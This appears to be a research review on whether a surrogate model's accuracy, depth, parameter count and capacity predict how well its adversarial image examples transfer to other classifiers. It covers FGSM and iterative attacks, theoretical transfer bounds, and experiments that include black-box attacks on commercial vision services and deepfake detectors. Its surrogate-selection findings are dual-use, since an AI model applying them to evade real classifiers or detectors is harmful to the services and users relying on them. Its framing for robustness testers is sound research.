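# Do accuracy, size and capacity predict how well a surrogate model's adversarial examples transfer?

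## Surrogates, targets and the three candidate predictors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For image classifiers, the alteration is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels, so a person still sees a dog in the photograph but the network labels it a teapot. The same altered image often misleads other networks too, even ones with a different architecture or different training images, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who cannot look inside a company's classifier can therefore compute adversarial examples on their own model and submit those.

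The surrogate, which many papers call the "source model", is the attacker's own model. The attacker knows its weights and can compute gradients through it. The target is the separately trained model that receives the adversarial images. In the strict form of the attack, the attacker neither knows the target's weights nor sends it trial images. How often the images mislead the target depends heavily on the surrogate. Before any attack runs, the attacker can easily find out the surrogate's accuracy, its size and, more loosely, its capacity, meaning the range of functions its architecture can represent. Researchers have tested all three as predictors of transfer, mostly with classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their results conflict.

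### From gradient to altered image

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower a loss, J, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise J, using the input gradient, which lists the rate at which J changes with each pixel value.

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an image can be altered. Under the most common rule, the maximum norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The Euclidean norm instead limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. After an initial comparison at larger budgets, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε at 16 or less, where a viewer sees at most a little noise.

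The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its true label and ∇J is the gradient of the loss J with respect to x. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry because, if the loss is roughly linear near x, J rises most when every pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases it.

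Suppose a classifier takes four pixel values between 0 and 1 and labels an image "cat" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.6 is positive. The cat image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) scores 0.4, which a logistic model converts into a probability of about 60%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which scores −0.4, so the classifier no longer labels the image "cat".

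A second classifier scores the same two images with x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 1.3. The original scores 0.3 and the altered image −0.1, so the attack transfers, even though the two classifiers have opposite signs on the fourth pixel. The change to that pixel raised the second classifier's score, but the changes to the other three lowered it by more. If the original had scored 0.5, the altered image would have scored 0.1 and the second classifier would still have been right. Transfer therefore depends both on how far the two gradients agree and on how far the target's score for the original image is from its decision threshold.

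Real images have many thousands of pixel values, so small changes to each one add up. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the shift in a linear classifier's score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to any one input stays at ε. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging change that the budget allows. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

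Deep networks are only roughly linear, and an attacker can do more damage to the surrogate by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)))

The step size is α, and "clip" moves any pixel outside the budget or the valid range back to the nearest limit. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel unit and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. Different papers call this method the basic iterative method, the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), and some versions add a random starting point.

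An attack that does more damage to the surrogate does not necessarily transfer better. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found the reverse in most of its ImageNet pairs, most clearly between related networks. Between two sizes of the convolutional network DenseNet, multi-step IGSM succeeded 73.6% of the time and single-step FGSM 38.5%. But from VGG-13, an older convolutional network, to ResNet-18, IGSM succeeded 26.8% of the time and FGSM 35.5%. In attacks on commercial cloud services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also found that single-step methods transferred better. Any claim that one surrogate transfers better than another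 should therefore specify the attack.

All of these attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. On ImageNet, that can mean mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, y*, and its single step reduces the loss for that label: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y*)). Targeted attacks succeed much less often than untargeted ones on a model that the attacker has not seen. Wu and colleagues got such low targeted success rates that they counted an attack as successful whenever the chosen label was among the target model's five most likely labels.

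### Counting what transfers

The transfer success rate is the share of images the target classified correctly before they were altered but misclassifies afterward. For example, suppose an attacker uses the surrogate to alter 1,000 images that both models classify correctly. If 950 of the altered images fool the surrogate and 430 fool the target, the transfer success rate is 430 out of 1,000, or 43%.

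Success can be counted in other ways. Suppose 30 of the 430 images never fooled the surrogate. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines success as an error by both models, which leaves 400 images, or 40%. Also dropping the 50 failures on the surrogate from the denominator gives 400 out of 950, or 42.1%. If all 430 had fooled the surrogate, this last method would have given 45.3%. Differences of this size matter a good deal when two surrogates transfer about equally well, but little when one transfers four times as well as the other.

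The choice of test images also affects the measured success rate. A target with 75% clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly) gets a quarter of the test set wrong without any attack, so a count over all images would include those errors as successful attacks. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using 5,000 ImageNet images that every model in the experiment classified correctly. However, the weakest model's errors then determine which images are excluded, and the remaining images are probably the easier ones. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, object to using success rates at a fixed budget and instead score a surrogate by the distortion its examples need.

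### Why the surrogate matters to a tester

Anyone testing how well a classifier withstands transferred attacks has to choose surrogates, just as an attacker does, and a poor choice makes the classifier look safer than it is. In Wu and colleagues' IGSM experiments on ResNet-101, adversarial images made with VGG-13 succeeded 10.8% of the time, while those made with DenseNet-161 succeeded 54.6% of the time under the same budget and number of steps.

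Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured the gap on a larger scale, with 60 detectors that label face images as real or manipulated. Averaged over all surrogates, success was 7.21% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 19.52% under a second method that optimises the image to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. They then counted an image as a success if any permitted surrogate, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. Success was then 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or its full set of manipulated training images.

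That last number is an upper bound because it assumes the attacker uses the best surrogate for each image, which nobody knows without trying the images on the target. It also mixes the benefit of choosing well with the benefit of many attempts, and the detectors are not ImageNet classifiers. But the direction agrees with what Maho and colleagues found on 48 models, nearly all from a public ImageNet library. For the target they use as an illustration, an attacker who picks a surrogate at random has almost an even chance of doing worse than an attack that uses no surrogate and only queries the target.

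### Accuracy, size, capacity and effective complexity

Researchers use "simple", "large" and "complex" for several different things, and much of the disagreement about transfer starts there.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary images. Size is measured by its number of parameters, number of layers or width. The two often rise together, though loosely. Wu and colleagues trained three ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks had 20, 44 and 56 layers and accuracies of 92.4%, 93.7% and 93.8%, so nearly tripling the depth raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Accuracy can also differ between models of the same size. When Mao and colleagues compared ResNets of the same depth, those pretrained on all of ImageNet were markedly more accurate than those that were not.

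Capacity is the range of functions that an architecture can represent. A linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries between classes, however it is trained, while a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough. Nobody has a convenient way to measure capacity in a large network, so researchers use size instead. Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, equate capacity with the number of parameters, and Wu and colleagues use that number as a rough measure.

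Effective complexity is the irregularity of the function a network actually learned, as distinct from capacity, which is what its architecture can represent. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained two copies of a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. With 784 input pixels, each copy has just under 42,000 parameters. One copy was trained without regularisation and the other with weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights and so favours smoother functions. The copies have the same size and capacity, and the researchers chose the settings so that test accuracy would be similar too. Their effective complexity still differs. The regularised copy has smaller input gradients, so its loss changes less for a given change in the pixels.

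Layer and parameter counts cannot distinguish these copies. Conversely, comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 varies size and capacity but does not control effective complexity. Mao and colleagues define complexity by layers and parameters, and acknowledge that Demontis and colleagues use the term for the size of the input gradients and the variability of the loss. Demontis and colleagues add that complexity in their sense can be compared only between models that come from the same learning algorithm, a restriction that later citations tend to omit. Larger gradients therefore do not show that a support-vector machine is more complex than a neural network.

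### What it would mean to predict transfer

A property predicts transfer if it correlates with transfer success across surrogates. To check this for accuracy, a tester can measure the clean accuracy and transfer success rate of, say, twenty surrogates, using the same target, attack and budget for each. A correlation coefficient near 1 means that more accurate surrogates almost always transfer better, one near −1 means that they almost always transfer worse, and one near 0 means that accuracy is not a useful linear predictor of transfer. Accuracy doesn't have to cause transfer to help a tester choose among downloaded models, as long as the correlation holds for new models.

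Surrogates have to be compared on the same target because a surrogate's transfer rate depends on the target. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, adversarial images made on VGG-13 fooled ResNet-101 10.8% of the time and VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-13, 90.7% of the time. The attack also has to stay the same because it changes which similarities between surrogate and target matter. Among the deepfake detectors of Mamede and colleagues, using the same network design in surrogate and target raised transfer by 22.34 percentage points under AutoAttack and 13.48 under the other attack, while shared pretraining raised it by 9.39 and 21.25 points, respectively.

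A correlation also needs enough surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested a related property, robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under direct attack. The study ranked 68 CIFAR-10 models with built-in defences, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and correlated robust accuracy with transfer separately for each attack. The coefficients lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the study concluded that robustness is not a significant factor. That conclusion is too strong for ten models, because by the usual approximation an observed coefficient of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86.

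Measuring every pair takes a lot of compute, so study designs involve compromises. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) started with 36 architectures, each in two training versions, for a total of 72 models and 5,184 ordered pairings. It then narrowed these to eight surrogates and sixteen targets. The surrogates are all among the smaller models in their families. This design can test whether small surrogates fool large targets, but surrogate size hardly varies within a family, so it cannot show how well a larger surrogate's examples would have transferred.

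### Two rival expectations

One argument predicts that adversarial examples from more accurate surrogates transfer better. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. Wu and colleagues extended this argument to accuracy. They reasoned that accurate models all approximate the true boundaries between classes, so their own boundaries should lie close together, while some of an inaccurate model's boundaries must lie elsewhere. The early evidence supports shared functions but does not quite show that accuracy improves transfer. Goodfellow's group found that when a deep network and a shallow, nearly linear one both misclassified the same altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This suggests that the two networks share linear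 behaviour, which a mediocre classifier can also have.

The other line of argument favours simpler surrogates. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack as climbing the surrogate's loss surface. If that surface is irregular, the attack can end at a local maximum that exists only because of the particular training sample. The same architecture would have different maxima if trained on fresh data. A smoother surrogate has fewer such maxima, so the attack follows gradients that other models are more likely to share. Wu and colleagues similarly reported that adversarial examples from deeper networks appeared less transferable, though they said they could not fully explain why.

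The two expectations conflict when larger models are also more accurate. Of the three CIFAR-10 ResNets above, the 56-layer network should be the best surrogate according to the first expectation, and the 20-layer network according to the usual reading of the second. But that reading uses depth as a proxy for irregularity, and a deeper network has not necessarily learned a more irregular function.

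## Surrogate accuracy

Accuracy is the easiest of the three candidate predictors to look up, since public model libraries usually list it beside each download. Wu and colleagues' shared-boundary argument is that the boundaries of accurate models lie close together, and that a perturbation that pushes an image across one boundary will usually push it across others nearby. If both premises hold, adversarial examples from an accurate surrogate should transfer well to an accurate target. The argument does not cover inaccurate targets, which matters for one of the experiments below.

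### What accuracy fixes and what it leaves open

On natural images, accuracy constrains how often two models disagree. If two models have error rates of 5% and 6%, both are right on at least 89% of the images. A model with 77% accuracy must disagree with a 94% accurate model on at least 17% of them, because the better model is right on at least that many images that the weaker one gets wrong. A poor model therefore cannot share all of a good model's decision boundaries, and to that extent the first premise is sound.

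Test accuracy is measured on natural images, so it doesn't limit how much two models can disagree about adversarial ones. Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are equally bright in every natural image. Cats look like (0.7, 0.7) and dogs like (0.3, 0.3). Three models can then be 100% accurate while using different rules: model A answers "cat" when the first pixel is above 0.5, model B when the second pixel is above 0.5, and model C when the two pixels add up to more than 1.

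FGSM on model A with a budget of 0.3 lowers only the first pixel, because the second has no effect on A's loss. This turns the cat into (0.4, 0.7), which model A classifies as a dog. Model B still classifies it as a cat, and so does model C, because the pixels add up to 1.1. Running FGSM on model C instead lowers both pixels, and all three models misclassify the result, (0.4, 0.4). C is therefore a much better surrogate than A, even though they have the same accuracy. Photographs contain plenty of similar redundancy (a cat's fur and ears usually appear together), so two networks can do equally well on a test set while relying on different parts of the evidence.

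The example also undermines the second premise. A is as similar to C as C is to A, yet C's adversarial image fools A and A's does not fool C. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry on ImageNet. Their multi-step IGSM examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, while those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in 15.9%. They concluded that similar decision boundaries are not enough to explain transfer. Similarity could still be part of the explanation. If VGG-13 is easier to fool than DenseNet-121, the rates in the two directions will differ however similar the models are.

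### Error rates in the transfer bounds

*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that do not share adversarial examples, derives lower and upper bounds on the transfer rate of targeted attacks. Both bounds depend on the models' performance on natural images.

Call the surrogate F and the target G, and write η for a model's error rate on natural images. The attack has a Euclidean budget of ε and makes the surrogate give the chosen wrong label with a probability of at least 1 − α. S is the lowest cosine between the two models' input gradients over all images and labels. The lower bound is then:

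P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S)

The constants c_F and c_G depend on the losses of F and G, on the size of their gradients, and on β, a cap on how fast those gradients change from one image to another.

Each percentage point of error in either model lowers the guaranteed transfer rate by one point, so the rate drops by 10 points if both models have 5% error and by 50 if both have 25%. This drop is weak evidence for choosing accurate surrogates because it has more to do with how transfers are counted than with the models' decision boundaries. *TRS* counts a transfer only if both models classified the original image correctly. If a tester uses only images that both models get right, as Wu and colleagues did on ImageNet, both error rates are zero on the test set and the guaranteed rate is not reduced.

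According to *TRS*, the gradient similarity S is then the only term that connects the two models. Accuracy does not determine S. In the two-pixel example, models A and B classify every natural image correctly, yet their gradients are at right angles.

The lower bound is also too loose to predict actual rates. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, every example that fools one fools the other. Yet the bound is zero or less whenever c_G + ε is positive, because the third term is then at least 1 − α and cancels the first. The inequality is therefore better evidence of which properties affect transfer than of how large their effects are.

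The upper bound uses each model's average loss on natural images, ξ, in place of its error rate:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²)

Here ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the chosen wrong label on any natural image, B is a cap on gradient size, and S̄ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. If the denominator is 2, at most 40% of examples can transfer when the average losses are 0.4 each, and at most 10% when they are 0.1 each. All else equal, the bound on transfer is lower for models that fit natural images better, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the shared-boundary argument. But the bound holds only while the denominator is positive, which requires a perturbation budget too small for gradients of size B to lower the loss by ℓ_min, so it doesn't apply to stronger attacks.

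### Weak surrogates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The best-known experimental support for accuracy as a predictor of transfer comes from Wu and colleagues. They took pretrained ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch and used each as a surrogate to attack VGG-19. They excluded VGG surrogates because adversarial examples from a model so similar to the target would transfer well whatever the surrogate's accuracy. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step IGSM, both with a perturbation budget of 15 out of 255.

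Researchers plotted each surrogate by its test error and number of parameters, and labeled each point with the surrogate's success rate. The strongest surrogates had both low test error and few parameters. Surrogates with a large test error did much worse, and so did those with many parameters. They also tried other targets and reported no difference.

The chart is reasonable evidence that the least accurate ImageNet models make poor surrogates, but weaker evidence that accuracy is the reason. The least accurate models in a public library are usually older or deliberately small designs, so they differ from the rest in architecture too. Wu and colleagues did not compute a correlation, and because two properties vary at once in the chart, it does not show how much a few points of accuracy affect transfer among good models.

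Their CIFAR-10 experiment includes the clearest case of a weak surrogate. They compared LeNet, a small early convolutional network, with ResNet-20 and DenseNet. The table shows success rates in percent at a budget of 10, with FGSM before the slash and five-step IGSM after it.

| Surrogate (clean accuracy) | Target: LeNet | Target: ResNet-20 | Target: DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (76.9%) | – | 29.0 / 30.8 | 28.7 / 30.6 |
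| ResNet-20 (92.4%) | 25.4 / 24.9 | – | 71.6 / 85.9 |
| DenseNet (94.2%) | 26.0 / 25.9 | 72.0 / 92.9 | – |

LeNet's examples fooled the two more accurate models less than a third of the time, while those models' examples fooled each other 72% to 93% of the time. Wu and colleagues think the probable cause is LeNet's low accuracy, which leaves its decision boundary far from those of the other two. Consistent with this, noisy gradients were evidently not what limited LeNet. Wu and colleagues repeated the attacks with gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, which removes local irregularities. With averaging, FGSM examples made on ResNet-20 fooled DenseNet 90.0% of the time, up from 71.6%, but LeNet's success rates changed by less than a percentage point.

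The LeNet column is evidence against the idea that accuracy makes a surrogate strong in general. ResNet-20 and DenseNet are far more accurate than LeNet, but their adversarial examples fooled it only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the shared-boundary argument, which concerns the distance between two models' boundaries. That distance should be the same whichever model is the surrogate. On that reading, high accuracy helps a surrogate because most targets are accurate too.

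Even the 25% may be an overstatement. Wu and colleagues describe selecting correctly classified images for ImageNet but mention no such selection for CIFAR-10, where LeNet gets 23.1% of unmodified images wrong. If the 25% includes those errors, the accurate surrogates' examples added only about two or three points to LeNet's error rate, whereas LeNet's examples added more than 20 points to the error rates of the better models.

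LeNet is also a single model and much simpler than the other two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its 76.9% accuracy from the effect of its design.

### Pretraining in attacks on commercial services

Mao and colleagues tested whether such findings hold for real-world systems by attacking four commercial vision services (Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud) without access to the models or their training data. They trained surrogate ResNets of three depths, with and without pretraining, on three versions of the training set: the plain images, an augmented set, and a set with adversarial images added. They ran nine attacks on each of these surrogates. Some Inception and VGG surrogates brought the total to 180 settings.

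The two tasks, each with 200 starting images, were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and labelling faces as male or female. Google's service did not offer the second task.

Each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, with a confidence score for each, which made the object task awkward to score. A service might label a photograph of a baseball "sports" and "sphere", for example. The researchers listed by hand which labels fit each class and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an adversarial image as misclassified (untargeted success) if none of the remaining labels fit its true class, and as matched (targeted success) if one of them fit the wrong class that the surrogate had chosen. An image can be matched without being misclassified if the service returns a label for each class.

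Pretraining raised the surrogates' accuracy by roughly 5%. In a linear regression on the 648 results from ResNet surrogates in the object task, pretraining was associated with a misclassification rate 1.8 percentage points lower and a matching rate 2.0 points higher. If accuracy brings a surrogate's boundaries closer to the target's, both rates should have risen. These shifts are modest but not trivial, since the misclassification and matching rates averaged about 14% and 7%, respectively, over the four services. The choice of attack mattered more, with FGSM's misclassification rate 7.3 points above that of the baseline attack, which adds one fixed perturbation to every image.

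On the face task, pretraining the surrogate led the services to mistake female faces for male 1.9 points more often and male faces for female 1.3 points more often.

Mao and colleagues concluded that the gap in accuracy between two models is a bad definition of their similarity. They suggested an explanation but did not test it. In a complex task, pretraining may leave the surrogate in a different local optimum from the target, with boundaries in different places, but the surrogate has also learned the classes better, so it still points a targeted attack in the right direction.

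A simpler explanation for the difference between the two tasks may be how the pretrained models were retrained. The researchers retrained the whole network for faces but only the last layer for objects. The pretrained object surrogates therefore relied on features learned from all of ImageNet, while the object surrogates without pretraining learned theirs from about 4,000 images of ten classes. Pretraining changed the data, the features and the training procedure as well as the accuracy.

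Mao and colleagues caution that their regressions show only correlation, but pretraining as they carried it out probably did cause the differences in transfer, since they chose which surrogates to pretrain and balanced the other settings. However, the design doesn't show that accuracy was the part of pretraining responsible. The result is a counterexample to the rule that a more accurate surrogate always transfers better, but it isn't evidence that accuracy reduces transfer.

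### Undertrained surrogates

A cleaner test compares surrogates with the same architecture and training data. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five network designs on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved each network after every epoch. They called a network fully trained at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images, and undertrained at earlier epochs with a higher loss.

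The DenseNet-121 target was 95.6% accurate before any attack. Multi-step examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 21.6%, and examples from the best undertrained version of the same ResNet-18 reduced it to 2.1%. Against GoogLeNet, the figures were 35.4% and 5.6%. On ImageNet, undertraining helped four of the five surrogate designs against every target, though by less. It made little difference for the fifth, MobileNetV2. The advantage also disappeared when both the surrogate and the target had been made robust by adversarial training.

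Miller and Vosoughi chose the best epoch after seeing how well each one transferred, which makes the undertrained surrogates look somewhat better than they are. However, for all but one of the attacks, the same epoch was best against every target, so gaps this large are unlikely to be luck. They attribute the advantage to a smoother loss and to gradients more like those of other models. Late training can make a model a worse surrogate even as it improves the model at its own task.

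### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy might predict transfer better than clean accuracy, because it constrains the model's decision boundaries in the region where adversarial examples lie, while clean accuracy only measures performance on natural images.

The one direct test is the ten-surrogate study in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 over nine attacks. The uncertainty around a coefficient of 0.5 follows from the standard approximation, which converts the coefficient r to a scale on which errors are roughly normal:

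z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. With n = 10 models, the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.192 to 1.290. Converted back to correlations, this is the wide range quoted earlier, −0.19 to 0.86. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten models would fail to find it significant about seven times in ten. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval excludes zero only if the study has at least 16 models.

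Testing nine attacks doesn't solve the problem, because all nine use the same ten surrogates. The mix of positive and negative coefficients is evidence against a strong relation that holds for every attack, but a moderate relation, or one that holds for only some attacks, remains possible.

Other results in the same study suggest that a single correlation might mislead, because which surrogate's examples transferred better depended on whether the target was defended. Undefended CIFAR-10 targets misclassified 6.0% of images without an attack. Averaged over the nine attacks, examples from undefended surrogates raised this to 77.4%, and examples from the most robust surrogate raised it to 28.2%. Defended targets misclassified 12.3% of images without an attack. Examples from undefended surrogates raised this to 14.8%, and examples from the most robust surrogate raised it to 20.6%. The order also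 reversed on ImageNet.

A surrogate's robust accuracy can therefore help or hurt transfer, depending on how the target was trained. If the targets include both defended and undefended models, the correlation between robust accuracy and transfer could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on the mix. The ten-surrogate test avoided this problem by attacking only defended models, but it also used only defended surrogates, so it left out the comparison with undefended surrogates, where robustness differs most.

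These results also count against clean accuracy as a predictor of transfer. The defended CIFAR-10 targets in the study averaged 87.7% clean accuracy and the undefended ones 94.0%, because training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. An attacker facing a defended target would therefore often do better with a defended surrogate, even though that kind is less accurate.

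### Is there an accuracy floor?

These findings could be consistent if accuracy matters up to a threshold but predicts little about transfer above it. A surrogate has to learn roughly the right boundaries before its adversarial examples work well against other models. After that, slightly higher test accuracy does not show whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the target.

This is plausible because the gap in accuracy between two models sets a minimum on how often they disagree. LeNet must disagree with DenseNet on at least 17.3% of natural images, while the minimum for ResNet-20 is only 1.8%. The closer two models are in accuracy, the less we can infer from it about how they differ.

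There is little direct evidence for an accuracy floor. On CIFAR-10 it comes from LeNet, and Wu and colleagues tested no surrogate between 76.9% and 92.4% accuracy, so the floor could be anywhere in that range. On ImageNet it comes from the high-error models in their chart. Mao and colleagues tried a two-layer network like the one in Demontis and colleagues' experiments, but it reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, where guessing gives 10%. They judged it too simple to serve as a surrogate, so surrogates with near-chance accuracy remain untested there.

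If a surrogate needs some minimum accuracy, that minimum cannot be a fixed number. An accuracy of 76.9% is poor for CIFAR-10, but the undefended ImageNet targets in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* averaged 75.8%. The minimum should depend on what other models achieve on the same task, and probably also on the target, since the accurate surrogates' adversarial examples transferred so poorly to LeNet.

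Miller and Vosoughi's saved networks offer a better test than LeNet because they cover the whole range of accuracy within a single design. In attacks between two separately trained ResNet-18s, transfer was strongest from surrogates saved between epochs 20 and 40 and weaker from those saved earlier or later. If a surrogate only needed to reach a minimum accuracy, transfer would improve early in training and then level off, which doesn't fit the later decline. For this design, at least, a tester who picked the checkpoint with the best validation score would have picked one of the weaker surrogates.

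## Surrogate size: depth and parameter count

Miller and Vosoughi's saved networks varied in accuracy but not in size. A model family allows roughly the reverse comparison, because its members differ in size but share a design and often a training recipe. A tester who has settled on ResNets, for example, still has to choose among versions with 18 to 152 layers. In some experiments adversarial examples from the small versions transfer best, and in others those from the large versions or one in the middle do. The results disagree partly because the experimenters defined size differently.

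### Depth, width and parameters

Depth is the number of layers with trainable weights on the longest path from image to output. Width is the number of units or channels in a layer. The parameter count adds up all the weights, so it grows with both. These measures can put the same models in very different orders:

| Model | Depth (layers) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138.4 million |
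| Inception-v3 | 48 | 23.8 million |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 60.2 million |

The parameter counts are calculated from each design's layer dimensions and exclude a side branch that Inception-v3 uses only in training. VGG-16 is the shallowest of the three and has the most parameters. One layer near its output connects 25,088 values to 4,096 units and has about 103 million weights.

The relationship between depth and parameter count also varies by model family. VGG-19 has 73% more layers than VGG-11 but only 8% more parameters (144 million against 133 million), so comparing VGGs tests depth almost on its own. Deeper ResNets also have more parameters, but parameter count doesn't rise in proportion to depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two convolutions, while ResNet-50 and larger ResNets use blocks of three. Moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 therefore changes the type of block, and it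 adds 16 layers but only 17% more parameters.

Wu and colleagues' ImageNet chart shows parameter counts, but they concluded from it that "deeper" models transfer less well. The chart also leaves out the VGGs, the family in which depth and parameter count diverge most. To check their conclusion, they varied depth directly in tests on small images.

### Depth tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The cleanest of these tests uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained four fully connected networks with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers of 500 units each, ranging from 7,850 to 2.15 million parameters. They attacked each network with FGSM examples generated on the other three, using a perturbation budget of 40 out of 255. The table shows the success rates in percent.

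| Surrogate | Target: 0 hidden layers | Target: 2 | Target: 4 | Target: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hidden layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

Success falls in every column as the surrogate gets deeper but hardly changes along the rows, so in this experiment the surrogate's depth mattered far more than the target's.

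Wu and colleagues describe all four networks as more than 98% accurate on test images, which would rule out accuracy as the cause. This can hardly be true of the network without hidden layers, because it is a linear classifier, and those normally get about 92% of MNIST digits right. The best surrogate in the table was therefore probably the least accurate one, the opposite of what happened with LeNet on CIFAR-10. The trend holds without that network, since success also falls from two hidden layers to four and from four to eight.

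The result may not hold for modern networks. A plain stack of eight fully connected layers has no skip connections, which let signals and gradients bypass a block in a ResNet. If depth makes a surrogate worse by degrading its gradients, the effect should be larger in plain networks than in ResNets of the same depth.

The CIFAR-10 test used ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers. All three have fewer than a million parameters and use the same building block, so they differ almost only in depth. With FGSM at a budget of 10, their examples fooled DenseNet 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of the time, respectively.

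The last of these numbers is an outlier. DenseNet was the easiest target for ResNet-20 and ResNet-44 but by far the hardest for ResNet-56. If a property of ResNet-56 as a surrogate caused this, it should also have lowered ResNet-56's success rates against ResNet-20 (66.2%) and ResNet-44 (62.9%). The effect is milder in the other comparisons. ResNet-20's examples fooled ResNet-44 more often than ResNet-56's did (70.4% against 62.9%), and they fooled ResNet-56 more often than ResNet-44's did (64.0% against 57.1%).

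Wu and colleagues acknowledge an exception against ResNet-20, where the 56-layer surrogate did slightly better than the 44-layer one (66.2% to 65.4%). Apart from the DenseNet outlier, the 20-layer network was a better surrogate than the deeper two by about six or seven points, but the test provides little evidence about any difference between 44 and 56 layers.

### ResNets on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues also attacked the same three targets using two ImageNet ResNets of very different depths, although they did not present this as a test of size. They ran IGSM for 100 small steps at a budget of 15. They then repeated the attack with five larger steps, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Both versions need 100 gradient computations per image. The table shows success rates in percent.

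| Target | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-34, averaged gradients | ResNet-152, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| VGG-13 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 74.8 | 71.1 |
| VGG-19 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |

As a surrogate, ResNet-34 was about six points better than ResNet-152 against the VGGs, but slightly worse against DenseNet-121. Averaging the gradients narrowed ResNet-34's lead against the VGGs and widened ResNet-152's lead against DenseNet-121.

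Whether ResNet-18 or ResNet-101 was the better surrogate also depended on the target. With five-step IGSM, ResNet-18's examples fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% for ResNet-101's. Against DenseNet-161, ResNet-101's examples succeeded more often, at 43.2% compared with 35.8% for ResNet-18's.

This weakens the conclusion from the ImageNet chart, whose target was VGG-19. Wu and colleagues state that other targets made no difference, but in their own tables the advantage of small ResNets is clear against VGGs and mostly disappears or reverses against DenseNets when the attack takes several steps. Their results with VGG surrogates contradict the rule more directly. In the 100-step attack, VGG-19 was a better surrogate than the smaller VGG-13 against all three targets from other families, by 2.4 to 3.0 points. With averaged gradients, it led by 6.6 to 8.3 points.

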